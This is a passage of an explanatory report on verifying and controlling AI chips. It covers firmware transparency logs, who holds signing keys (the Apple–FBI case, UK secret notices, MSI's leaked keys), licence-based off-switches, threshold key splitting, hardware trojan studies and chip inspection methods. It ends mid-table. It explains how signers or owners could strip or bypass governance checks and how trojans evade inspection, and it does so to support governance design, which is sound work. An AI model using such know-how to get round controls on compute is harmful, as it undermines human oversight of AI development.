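1. A developer commits the change to a public repository. The commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the complete source, so everyone can refer to exactly the same version. Both sides read what the new code counts, what it reports and to whom.
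2. The vendor publishes the build instructions and archives the compiler and every other tool.
3. The vendor, the regulator, the buyer and perhaps a university in a third country each build the unsigned file and publish its hash. If one hash differs, the release waits until someone has explained why.
4. The vendor adds an entry to the log with the commit's identifier, the file's hash, the chip models and the rollback number. Witnesses from both sides sign the new checkpoint.
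5. After a fixed waiting period, the signing authority signs the file. It publishes the signature separately, so that anyone can paste it into their own build and get the complete shipped file.
6. The owner downloads the file, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures, and checks them before installing the update. The chip checks the signature and the rollback number.
7. The chip restarts, measures the firmware and signs a report containing the hash. The regulator and the buyer each compare this hash with the log and with their own build.

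The regulator and the buyer make the same comparison for opposite reasons. Without a match, the regulator could withhold the next licence and the buyer could keep the chip out of service, just as Apple's devices refuse to proceed.

The log also has to cover settings. Governance firmware might read the address of a reporting server or the key of a licence provider from a separate file. Changing that address would send the reports to someone else without changing the program's hash.

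A buyer with a secret data centre can check an update without connecting the data centre to the internet. The inclusion proof and the signatures fit on a memory stick, and verifying them does not reveal where the chips are.

The vendor could also make the chip itself require the proof. A secret government order to sign a special version would then not be enough, because the vendor would also have to put that version in the public log. But the chip would need either a permanent set of witness keys or a way to replace them when a witness closes down, and whoever controlled that replacement would have considerable power.

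### Where the checks stop

A chip that requires only a signature will run a bad release whether or not the release is in the log. The log helps people find out afterwards and prove who published it. Even a chip that requires an inclusion proof will accept a harmful release that the vendor has logged, unless someone reads the code in time and has the power to stop it. A waiting period gives reviewers time but also delays urgent security fixes, so the parties would need a rule for emergencies.

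Rollback protection can make the damage from a bad release harder to undo, because an owner whose chip has loaded that release may have to wait for the signing authority to issue a new one.

Some vendors encrypt firmware to protect trade secrets or make attacks harder. Outsiders can then check that everyone receives the same encrypted file, but without the key they cannot compare it with their own build. The chip could decrypt the firmware and report a hash that matches their build, but they would have to trust the chip's report of what the file contains. Publishing the firmware unencrypted, as Apple has done with its bootloader, avoids this problem.

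Every final comparison still relies on the chip's own report, which a malicious circuit could falsify. Apple's use of two vendors suggests a partial remedy: a separate security chip could measure the firmware as it enters the AI chip and sign its own report. That report could confirm which file was loaded, but not which instructions the processor then ran.

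## Who can sign a firmware update

Publishing an AI chip's firmware lets outsiders check the current version, but the chip will also accept any later version that the signing authority has signed. Suppose reviewers from two rival states read a chip's governance firmware, rebuild it and agree that it only counts computation. The vendor could later sign an update that also reports the chip's location, or one that stops the chip during a diplomatic crisis, and either update would pass secure boot just as the reviewed version did.

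Whoever holds the signing key still has to get the update onto the chip. An owner whose data centre has no internet connection can refuse to install it, but then goes without security fixes. Governments and vendors can discourage refusal by making warranties or future purchases conditional on installing the update.

### Signing keys and escrowed keys

A signing key therefore gives its holder a kind of exceptional access, even if nobody created it for that purpose. It differs from Clipper's key escrow in several ways:

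| | Clipper's escrowed keys | A vendor's firmware signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | Two escrow agents, each with one component of every chip's key | Usually the vendor alone |
| What it opens | One chip's calls, including old recordings | Anything that new firmware can reach, once the chip has loaded it |
| Whether its use is visible | Not to the callers, because the agency decrypts its own copy of the call | Possibly, because the chip has to load a new file and its attestation report should contain a new hash |
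| Whether one compromise reaches every device | Not if a thief gets the key of a single chip | Usually yes, for every chip that trusts the signing key |

Escrowed keys only let an agency listen, while new firmware can also change what a device does, for example by making a meter give false readings. The owner is more likely to notice new firmware than the use of an escrowed key, as long as someone compares the firmware's hash with a public list. But the vendor can restrict a firmware file to a single device, as OpenTitan's signature check allows. The US government asked Apple for this kind of file in 2016.

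### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and wounded 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. The FBI had a search warrant and the employer's consent, but not the passcode. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses, and after ten wrong guesses it might have destroyed the key to its data.

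On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays that the software added between attempts. It suggested that Apple do this with a signed file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave the stored data alone. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the file in-house by loading it on its own premises and giving the FBI remote access.

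The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) gave this and Apple's control of the source code as reasons why nobody else could help. In a footnote to its next filing, the US Department of Justice (2016) said that the FBI could not change the software itself without the source code and Apple's "private electronic signature". The department had not demanded them because it expected Apple to find that less palatable, but it offered this alternative if Apple preferred it. It also cited a case in which an appeals court had upheld penalties against a company for disobeying an order that included handing over a private encryption key. Even if Apple had published all its source code, the FBI would still have needed the signature.

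The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In a 1977 case about a telephone company, the Supreme Court had considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it and whether its help was necessary. The Department of Justice argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had kept exclusive control over the software on its phones. It called the burden modest because Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Apple's exclusive signing key supported the government's case on closeness and necessity. A chip vendor that holds the only signing key could face the same argument.

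Apple (2016) replied that the Act only fills gaps in court procedure and had never allowed a judge to make a private company create new software. It also cited a 1994 telephone surveillance law that bars agencies from requiring communications providers to adopt a specific design. The government answered that this law dealt with live interception by telephone carriers and did not limit the courts. Apple also raised constitutional objections, including that an order to write code was compelled speech, as MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reported.

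The two sides also disagreed about the danger to other users. The government said that anyone who stole the file could unlock only Farook's phone, because changing the identifier would make the signature invalid, and that signing a file does not reveal the signing key. This description of the technology was sound. Apple was more worried about later court orders, which the identifier would not prevent, and asked what would separate "GovtOS today" from "LocationTrackingOS and EavesdropOS tomorrow".

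No appeals court settled the matter. A judge in New York had refused a similar request on 29 February 2016, and the government was seeking a review of that decision. On 28 March the government told the US District Court for the Central District of California that it had got into Farook's phone without Apple, using a method from an outside party. The court then cancelled its order in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

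### Secret notices in Britain

Apple could fight the FBI's order in public, but a company that receives a technical capability notice from the British government under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 cannot legally discuss it. Such a notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, newspapers have reported since February 2025 that Apple received one. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices.

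The first notice reportedly applied to users worldwide. On 24 February 2025 Apple announced it was withdrawing the setting in Britain. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had replaced the notice with one covering only British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended that month because circumstances had changed, and the company reportedly brought another in August 2026.

On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. But the tribunal inferred that the government had itself authorised briefings to the press, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both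 sides of the case.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. A hearing on that question was due to be held in the first half of 2027, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The text of the notice remains secret. On 21 November new British users still could not turn the setting on, and Apple had not given existing users a deadline for turning it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

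A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that strict safeguards apply. No public evidence shows that the government asked Apple to sign special firmware. The case is relevant to AI chips because almost two years passed between the first reports and official confirmation. If a chip vendor received a secret order to sign an update, its customers could not count on the vendor to warn them.

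### When someone steals the key

In April 2023 the Taiwanese computer maker MSI confirmed that attackers had broken into its systems. The attackers then published stolen files, and the security company Binarly found private keys among them. Some were for signing the firmware of dozens of MSI products. Others belonged to Boot Guard, Intel's version of secure boot, in which the computer's maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses. MSI could not change those fuses in computers it had already sold. Anyone with the files could therefore sign start-up code that those computers would accept as MSI's, though an attacker would still have needed a way to install it.

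Companies often keep signing keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign files without releasing the key. This makes a key harder to copy but does not stop an authorised employee from signing a bad file, whether by choice, for a bribe or under a court order. The chip cannot distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from one made under coercion.

### How a licence becomes an off-switch

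A licence requirement lets someone stop a chip without sending it anything. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version for chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and a small protected memory. Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three. A regulator signs each licence, which allows one chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second. When the cycles run out, the chip stops computing until it receives another licence.

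The regulator can therefore switch off a chip by not signing a new licence. This works even on smuggled and offline chips, which an "off" command might never reach. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government could then let companies keep selling chips to countries with a smuggling problem, since it could deactivate any that turned up somewhere under export controls. But the buyer depends on the regulator's goodwill for as long as he uses the chip. He could stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

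The design has two signing authorities, and the vendor is the more powerful one. The chip checks the regulator's licences against a public key stored in the firmware, and only the vendor's signature protects that firmware. Anyone who can sign firmware could remove the licence check, or replace the regulator's key with their own and take control of the off-switch. Petrie estimates that a vendor could develop a robust version of the design in about six months and deliver it to existing chips as an update. A buyer could purchase a chip with no licence check, verify this from the source code, and later have to choose between installing an update that adds one and losing the warranty or easier access to future chips.

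In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would generate a random number and allow its operation only after receiving a licence signed for that number. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip with the H100's 80 billion. To bypass the check, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

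The regulator's public key would be part of the circuit, so neither the vendor nor anyone else could any longer change it with an update. A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences for all the chips that trust it. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, those chips would stop for good. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, so the owner needs new licences to resume work after a power cut. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but add places from which it could be stolen.

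### Splitting the key among several holders

The same idea works for firmware. In a threshold scheme with five holders and a threshold of three, any three can sign a release and any two cannot. The simplest version puts five public keys in the chip, which counts the valid signatures. Another version keeps a single public key and divides the private key into shares. To do this, mathematicians hide the private key s in a curve:

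f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The numbers a and b are random, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Each of the five holders receives one of the shares f(1) to f(5). Three points determine the curve and therefore s, which is f(0). Two points fit one curve for every possible value of s, so two holders together learn nothing about s. The holders never need to bring their shares together to sign. Three of them each compute part of a signature, and a program combines the parts into an ordinary signature that the chip can check.

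If one machine chooses s and hands out the shares, it has the whole key, as the workstation that generated Clipper's keys would have. The holders can avoid this by each contributing random numbers to the curve, so that no machine ever has s.

Now suppose that an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of compromising each holder, independently of the others. To forge a release he needs at least three:

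- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. The total is about 0.0086, compared with 0.1 for a single holder. But any three holders can block a security fix by refusing to sign, because only two are left. The next table assumes that each holder also has a 0.1 probability of refusing or being unreachable.

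| Signatures needed, out of five | Probability of a forgery | Refusals that block a fix | Probability of a blocked fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4095 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.0815 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 3 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.0815 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.4095 |

A higher threshold makes updates harder to forge but causes more fixes to be blocked. The parties could adjust this tradeoff by adding holders, but all the forgery figures in the table hold only if compromising one holder does not make it easier to compromise another.

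A government with legal power over several holders breaks this assumption, because it can compel all of them with the same order. Suppose three of the five are in one country, and its government has a 0.05 probability of secretly ordering them to sign. The probability of a forgery is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058, nearly seven times the original figure. With only two holders in that country, the government would still need a signature from one of the other three, and the probability falls to about 0.022. Adding a sixth and seventh holder in the same country would not help, since the same order could cover them too.

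Splitting a signing key among holders in five countries is not enough to protect it. A parent company can instruct its foreign subsidiaries, and a government's order can apply abroad. The first British notice to Apple, for example, reportedly applied to users worldwide. If holders keep their shares in the same model of security module, one flaw may also compromise all of those shares.

Suppose two rival states have two key holders each, and a neutral country has a fifth. With a threshold of three, either state could sign a release if it won over or coerced the neutral holder. A threshold of four would prevent this, because every release would need a holder from each state, but either state could then block a fix. The higher threshold may still suit rivals better, since each would probably fear the other's update more than a delayed fix.

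### Other ways to limit the signer

The chip could require the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, which would let the owner block updates. Caliptra can already support this, while OpenTitan lets a new owner take over signing the later stages of the firmware. However, an owner who has found a loophole can refuse the update that closes it. The regulator could respond by denying licences to chips with old firmware, but then the owner must accept the update or have a chip that stops working. The owner's government may also be able to compel the owner to sign.

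Mandatory logging, in which the chip rejects any release missing from the public log, makes secret updates harder. Under this rule, Apple could not have made a working file for Farook's phone without leaving public evidence of it. A court could still order Apple to add the entry, and an entry containing only a hash would not reveal what the file does. The rule also makes updates depend on the log and its witnesses being available.

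The chip could also enforce a waiting period after each log entry. It has no reliable clock if the owner controls its power, so it could use dates signed by the log's witnesses and wait until, say, 30 days after the entry. During that time attackers can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack chips that don't have it yet. An emergency procedure would shorten the wait, but anyone who wanted to install a harmful update would also claim an emergency. The parties could require more signatures for urgent releases, for example four out of five instead of three, but this makes it more likely that an urgent fix is blocked.

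Designers can also use the hardware to limit what the firmware can do. If the governance processor is wired to a cycle counter but not to the memory that holds the AI model, no update can make it copy the model. If the circuit prevents it from slowing the chip below half speed, no update can make it shut the chip down. These limits bind every signer, including one acting under a court order. They also give regulators less flexibility, because regulators have to decide years in advance what powers they will need. Current chips are not built this way. The H100's largest firmware file, for example, runs on the processor that manages the whole chip. A buyer would also need evidence that the finished silicon contains the limits in the published design.

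The most drastic remedy is to put the governance code in ROM and allow no updates. Nobody could then add anything after the audit, and there would be no firmware signing key to steal or demand. But every mistake would also be permanent, and reviewers have found mistakes in both Caliptra's ROM code and OpenTitan's circuit. An owner who discovered such a flaw in a meter that can't be updated could exploit it for as long as the chip worked, and the regulator could only refuse to license the chip or demand its replacement.

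## Looking for hidden changes in finished chips

Limits wired into a chip protect its buyer only if the finished silicon contains them and no way around them. Inspectors cannot hash a chip like a firmware file, and to see every transistor they normally have to mill and etch the chip, which destroys it.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a longtime designer of open hardware, concludes that publishing a design is not enough to establish trust in hardware. In *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, Huang, Cross and Marble (2019) point out that most people who trust open-source software have never read its code. They rely on others who have, and a hash confirms that their copy is the one those others checked. No similar check shows that the chip in a customer's computer matches the one examined in a laboratory. The three compare this to a known weakness in software, where an attacker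 changes a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it.

Huang and his colleagues take their examples from ordinary fraud. A chip sold as a secure microcontroller turned out to contain a much simpler part. In a batch of 1,000 circuit boards that Huang had ordered, about 3% failed their tests because someone had erased the engineering-sample markings from some chips and mixed those chips with regular stock. A secure factory probably wouldn't have prevented either fraud, since chips also pass through distributors, couriers and customs. The researchers still want open designs, because reviewers can find mistakes in them.

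### Kinds of hidden change

The simplest hardware trojans add logic gates to a circuit or replace existing ones. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a 2013 paper, describes a change that is harder to see because it only alters the electrical properties of existing transistors. Every wire still looked correct, so the change resisted detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good. One of the paper's two test designs came from the random-number generator in Intel processors. A root of trust with a weakened generator could seem to work normally while producing keys that an attacker can guess. Becker and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

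In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) manufactured a processor with a malicious analogue circuit, which responds to continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. The circuit can be as small as a single gate. It stayed inactive while the researchers ran a range of ordinary programs, but a program written to trigger it gained full control of the processor. Tools that verify digital designs would miss such a circuit.

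Yang and colleagues describe a tradeoff for the attacker. Altered transistors are very hard to see, but they must use the existing circuit and cannot easily wait for a rare signal, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose them. A more elaborate trigger is harder to detect by testing but takes up more space on the chip. Inspectors therefore need both tests and images. The researchers also note that openness can help an attacker at the foundry, who starts with a layout and has to work out which wires matter. A public specification makes that easier.

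### Four chips under the microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public evidence on imaging. The experiment, in Bochum, Germany, tested how well inspectors could find small changes in chips from four manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm) after the approximate size of their smallest features.

Thorben Moos had designed the chips and had them made during his doctoral research. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead, which creates the same mismatch, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. It made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler. (Cells are the standard building blocks of a layout, such as logic gates, and filler cells occupy the gaps between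 them.) In the other six, the chip had a different cell from the one in the file. The blue team did not know what to look for or where:

1. It milled away the back of the package and etched off the silicon beneath the transistors.
2. It photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope and joined the pictures together. The 65 nm chip took 4,225 of them.
3. Software aligned the result with the layout file and cut out a picture of each cell.
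4. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for vias, the vertical contacts that connect working cells to the wires.
5. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of a cell that had the same label.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
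| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt was a recurring problem, and on the smallest chip a single hair could cover a whole row of cells. Puschner and colleagues report that the four scans took 146 hours of microscope time and 14 hours of computing, not counting sample preparation, but they don't give a monetary cost.

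The experiment assumed that the designer was honest and that any change happened at the foundry or in transit. The images also showed only the lowest layer, so a change confined to the wiring above it would not have appeared.

### Cells that look the same

The red team had placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to spot. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the same images to find out whether changes were missed because the pictures were blurry or because of the cells themselves.

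For each type of cell, they averaged up to 50 pictures to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. A pair's score is the share of vias that have no match in the other cell. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older generations but only 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs of 28 nm cells had identical patterns, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. No two 65 nm cells had identical patterns, but some came close. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. Sharper pictures alone will therefore not solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse in more advanced processes, though they had only one set of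 28 nm cells to judge from.

They also showed that, in simulated layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core, replacing two or three cells with lookalikes disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the chips. This change would become obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden, and a version that stayed hidden would need many more replacements. Still, a root of trust also depends on yes-or-no decisions like this one, such as whether a signature is valid.

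The designer can remedy this before manufacture with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and speed and power worsened by less than 0.05%. An attacker at the foundry can still insert those cells, but they no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. A government that commissioned governance hardware could require this remedy.

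Their comparison method also found all of the original 40 changes. It raised fewer false alarms than the 2023 method on three of the chips but many more on the 65 nm chip, where it misidentified bright spots as vias.

### From a test chip to an AI chip

Nvidia's H100 has an 814 mm² die and is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nm. At the speed of the 28 nm scan, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to scan a single H100, and it would also have to take much sharper images. Newer AI chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell join two large dies. Several microscopes could share the work, and Steffen Becker of the Bochum team told Ruhr University Bochum that some microscopes are built specifically for imaging chips.

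Inspectors could save time by scanning only the root of trust and the meter, which might take days. But a hidden circuit elsewhere on the die could feed the meter false readings or let the chip compute without it. To rule that out, inspectors would also have to examine the connections around these parts and everything that could bypass them.

### How many chips to examine

Because a full inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can only examine a sample, and some governance proposals include random scans of this kind. Suppose a share *a* of the chips is altered and an inspection detects an altered chip with probability *d*. The probability of finding at least one altered chip among *n* random samples is

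1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered and inspection always works, each sampled chip has a 0.99 probability of showing no alteration. The probability that 299 sampled chips all show none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05.

| Altered chips | Detection rate | Samples | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 299 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 95% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 100% | 299 | 3% |
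| 10 in 100,000 | 100% | about 25,900 | 95% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| All | 50% | 5 | 97% |

The Bochum team achieved the 50% rate for replaced cells at 28 nm. However, the formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable if dust causes the misses, but if the attacker has used a perfect lookalike, the same method will miss it in all 598 samples.

A change in the masks appears in every chip printed from them, so a single good inspection can find it. Sampling works best against this kind of change, which a foundry could use to put a backdoor into a whole product line. An attacker who wants to reach one customer can avoid such easy detection by altering or swapping a few chips in transit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips in a shipment of 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy more than a quarter of the shipment.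 They would also have to draw the samples from that customer's delivery after it arrived, since chips from the vendor's general stock would all be clean.

At $30,000 per chip, even 299 samples would cost about $9 million, excluding the cost of inspection. Sampling may still deter an attacker who needs to alter thousands of chips and fears exposure. Huang, Cross and Marble reject sampling for security hardware because one bad server in a thousand may be enough to break into a network. They want users to check every chip, which requires a method that leaves the chip intact.

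### Looking through the back of a chip

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, a range in which an ordinary digital camera's sensor can still detect some light. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) uses this overlap to photograph chips already soldered to a circuit board. Huang removes the camera's infrared filter and shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, bounces off the lowest layer of metal wires and returns to the camera. The signal is about a hundredth as strong as with visible light, so he uses a brighter lamp and exposures of several seconds. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many packages for phone chips and fast processors do.

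The sharpest images in Huang's paper show about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for this wavelength. A simple logic gate in a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera cannot make out single gates, but memory blocks and other large components are easy to count. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², so one pixel would cover about 125 of them, and the single-gate addition that Yang and colleagues built would not be visible.

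Huang therefore combines the camera with self-tests. A trojan can contain extra circuitry that gives the right answers during a test, but the chip's designer can make those answers depend on so much of the chip's internal state that this circuitry would have to be large enough to photograph. Huang estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm and that smaller processes would need more. This is a rough calculation, and he has not tested it against a real trojan.

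The camera would not detect altered transistors, and Huang thinks that electron microscopes and X-rays would miss them too. Dorschel and colleagues think that special techniques can make such alterations visible under an electron microscope, but expect that examining a whole chip this way would be extremely costly. One X-ray method can show a chip's transistors without destroying it, but it needs a light source the size of a building. The owner would have to send the chip there and trust everyone who handled it on the way back.

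Huang has since helped make the Baochip-1x, a chip meant to be inspected with infrared light, which TSMC manufactures in a 22 nm process. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, the sales page for a board that reached its funding goal in March 2026, says the chip's package was designed for this method. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, a post on Huang's blog, the source is public for every part that computes on data but closed for the internal bus, the USB interface and the analogue parts. Huang compares the closed parts to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged, but concedes that he cannot rule out a backdoor in them. By the time of the post, he had handed out hundreds of samples and expected to have a few thousand chips for sale, with more late in 2026.

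In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, May 2026), Huang describes how infrared images can help a chip's owner look for hidden memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Software would be very unlikely to find this memory, and it would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use. But even the smallest memory block is far larger than a pixel in an infrared image, so an owner can count the blocks and check the total against the source code. On the Baochip-1x, the two match. Someone with enough access at the foundry might still fit a few dozen extra bytes into an existing block, and Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably, but not certainly, reveal this at 22 nm. He used an expensive laser microscope for his images, but says a home-built version shows many of the same details.

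This method suits an owner who trusts nobody else, including the vendor. A regulator's inspectors could also use it during a visit to check that a data centre had not replaced its chips with different ones. But a sealed, opaque enclosure would block the camera.

Huang, Cross and Marble propose avoiding trust in a particular piece of silicon by using a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic the user sets up after buying it. The user can load a processor built from public source, and a small change to the source moves the processor's parts to different places on the chip. An attacker at the foundry therefore cannot know in advance which transistors to tamper with. The resulting processor is slow, at about 100 megahertz, and uses five to ten times as much power as a custom chip. It is unsuitable for training AI models but might be adequate for a small separate meter or security chip.

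### Why inspectors need the layout

The Bochum team could recognise a wrong cell because Moos had the layout files. The RTL would not have been enough, because design software can turn the same RTL into many different layouts. With a chip like OpenTitan, whose layout is apparently closed, even an outsider with a perfect image of the chip would have to work out what each gate does and compare the result with the source. Without any reference, inspectors can compare chips with one another. This can reveal a few altered chips in a shipment, but not a change in the masks, because every chip made from them would have it.

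Designers keep layouts secret because competitors could copy them and attackers could use them to work out where to aim a laser. Foundries keep some of their own designs secret too. Huang, Cross and Marble explain that a designer often leaves an empty space for memory, and the foundry inserts its own design just before production. The same can happen with the ROM and with the fuses that hold keys, so the company whose name is on the chip may not have a complete layout of its own root of trust. Foundries also adjust the shapes on the masks and repair defects in them, so the masks differ from the layout even without tampering.

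Inspectors may not need a chip's full layout. Puschner and colleagues published reduced layout files with their images, and their method takes its reference pictures from the chip itself. The method requires the location of each cell and a record of which cells are of the same type, but not how the foundry draws them. A vendor could give such a file to inspectors from both sides under a confidentiality agreement. The inspectors would also need evidence that the file matches the public RTL, because if the vendor had put a backdoor into the layout and handed over that same layout, the chip would still match it.

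## Controlling who makes the chip

A government that cannot inspect every finished chip can try to control the factory instead. The United States has done this for military chips since 2004 through its Trusted Foundry programme, which relies on approved companies and staff with security clearances. The approach is weak for AI chips because the approved factories have fallen well behind the most advanced ones, and because a rival state has no reason to accept US approval.

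### One trusted supplier

In 2003 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Paul Wolfowitz, called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications systems (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Pentagon and the NSA started a programme to do this a year later, with IBM as the only provider of secure foundry services. By 2007 they had extended it to companies that design, assemble, test and package chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits these suppliers.

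Accreditation mainly concerns people and procedures. A supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office. In August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met the Pentagon's needs. Accredited companies can bid for work but are not guaranteed any. Reasons a company might not apply include the cost, the fear of failing and the small market, according to a discussion recorded by the National Academies.

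The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2012) requires chips designed or adapted for a specific military use to come from accredited suppliers. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the microelectronics in US military systems, and it would not cover an AI chip from a vendor's standard range.

IBM was losing money on its chip factories, and in October 2014 it announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. GlobalFoundries operated in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates. The US government approved the transfer after a national-security review. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, the factories went into a separate US subsidiary bound by a special security agreement. The Pentagon could accept a foreign owner because it still supervised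 the factories, which a foreign buyer of chips cannot do.

The new owner did not keep up with the most advanced processes. In 2017 the one trusted factory was limited to 32 nm and larger, as Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*. The following year GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes smaller than 12 nm. The Pentagon accredited the company's 12 nm process only in March 2023 and had no plan then to accredit a more advanced one. By 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips used a 4 nm process. The military orders small numbers of many different chips, too few to pay for a leading-edge factory of its own.

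### From cleared staff to production data

Mercury Systems' *A New Paradigm for Defense-Grade Advanced Microelectronics* quotes Mark Lewis, then a senior research official at the Pentagon, calling the Trusted Foundry a "failed model". His department wanted to use ordinary commercial factories and look for signs of tampering in their production data, an approach it called quantifiable assurance.

Modern chip factories already measure wafers at many steps to find defects. An outside analyst could use the records of these measurements to check whether one customer's wafers were treated differently or sat for several hours without explanation, and whether the factory made more chips than the customer ordered.

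A congressional committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review the idea, and she assembled 27 experts from government, the defence and chip industries, and universities. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), they describe the Trusted Foundry as based on trusting humans and the new method as based on trusting data. They found that the Trusted Foundry mainly keeps classified designs secret and assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice also prevents tampering. They thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not sabotaged production, but said that this was impossible to prove.

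They also objected to the new method's name, because nobody can put a number on assurance. They rated the danger that someone alters a chip at each stage:

| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
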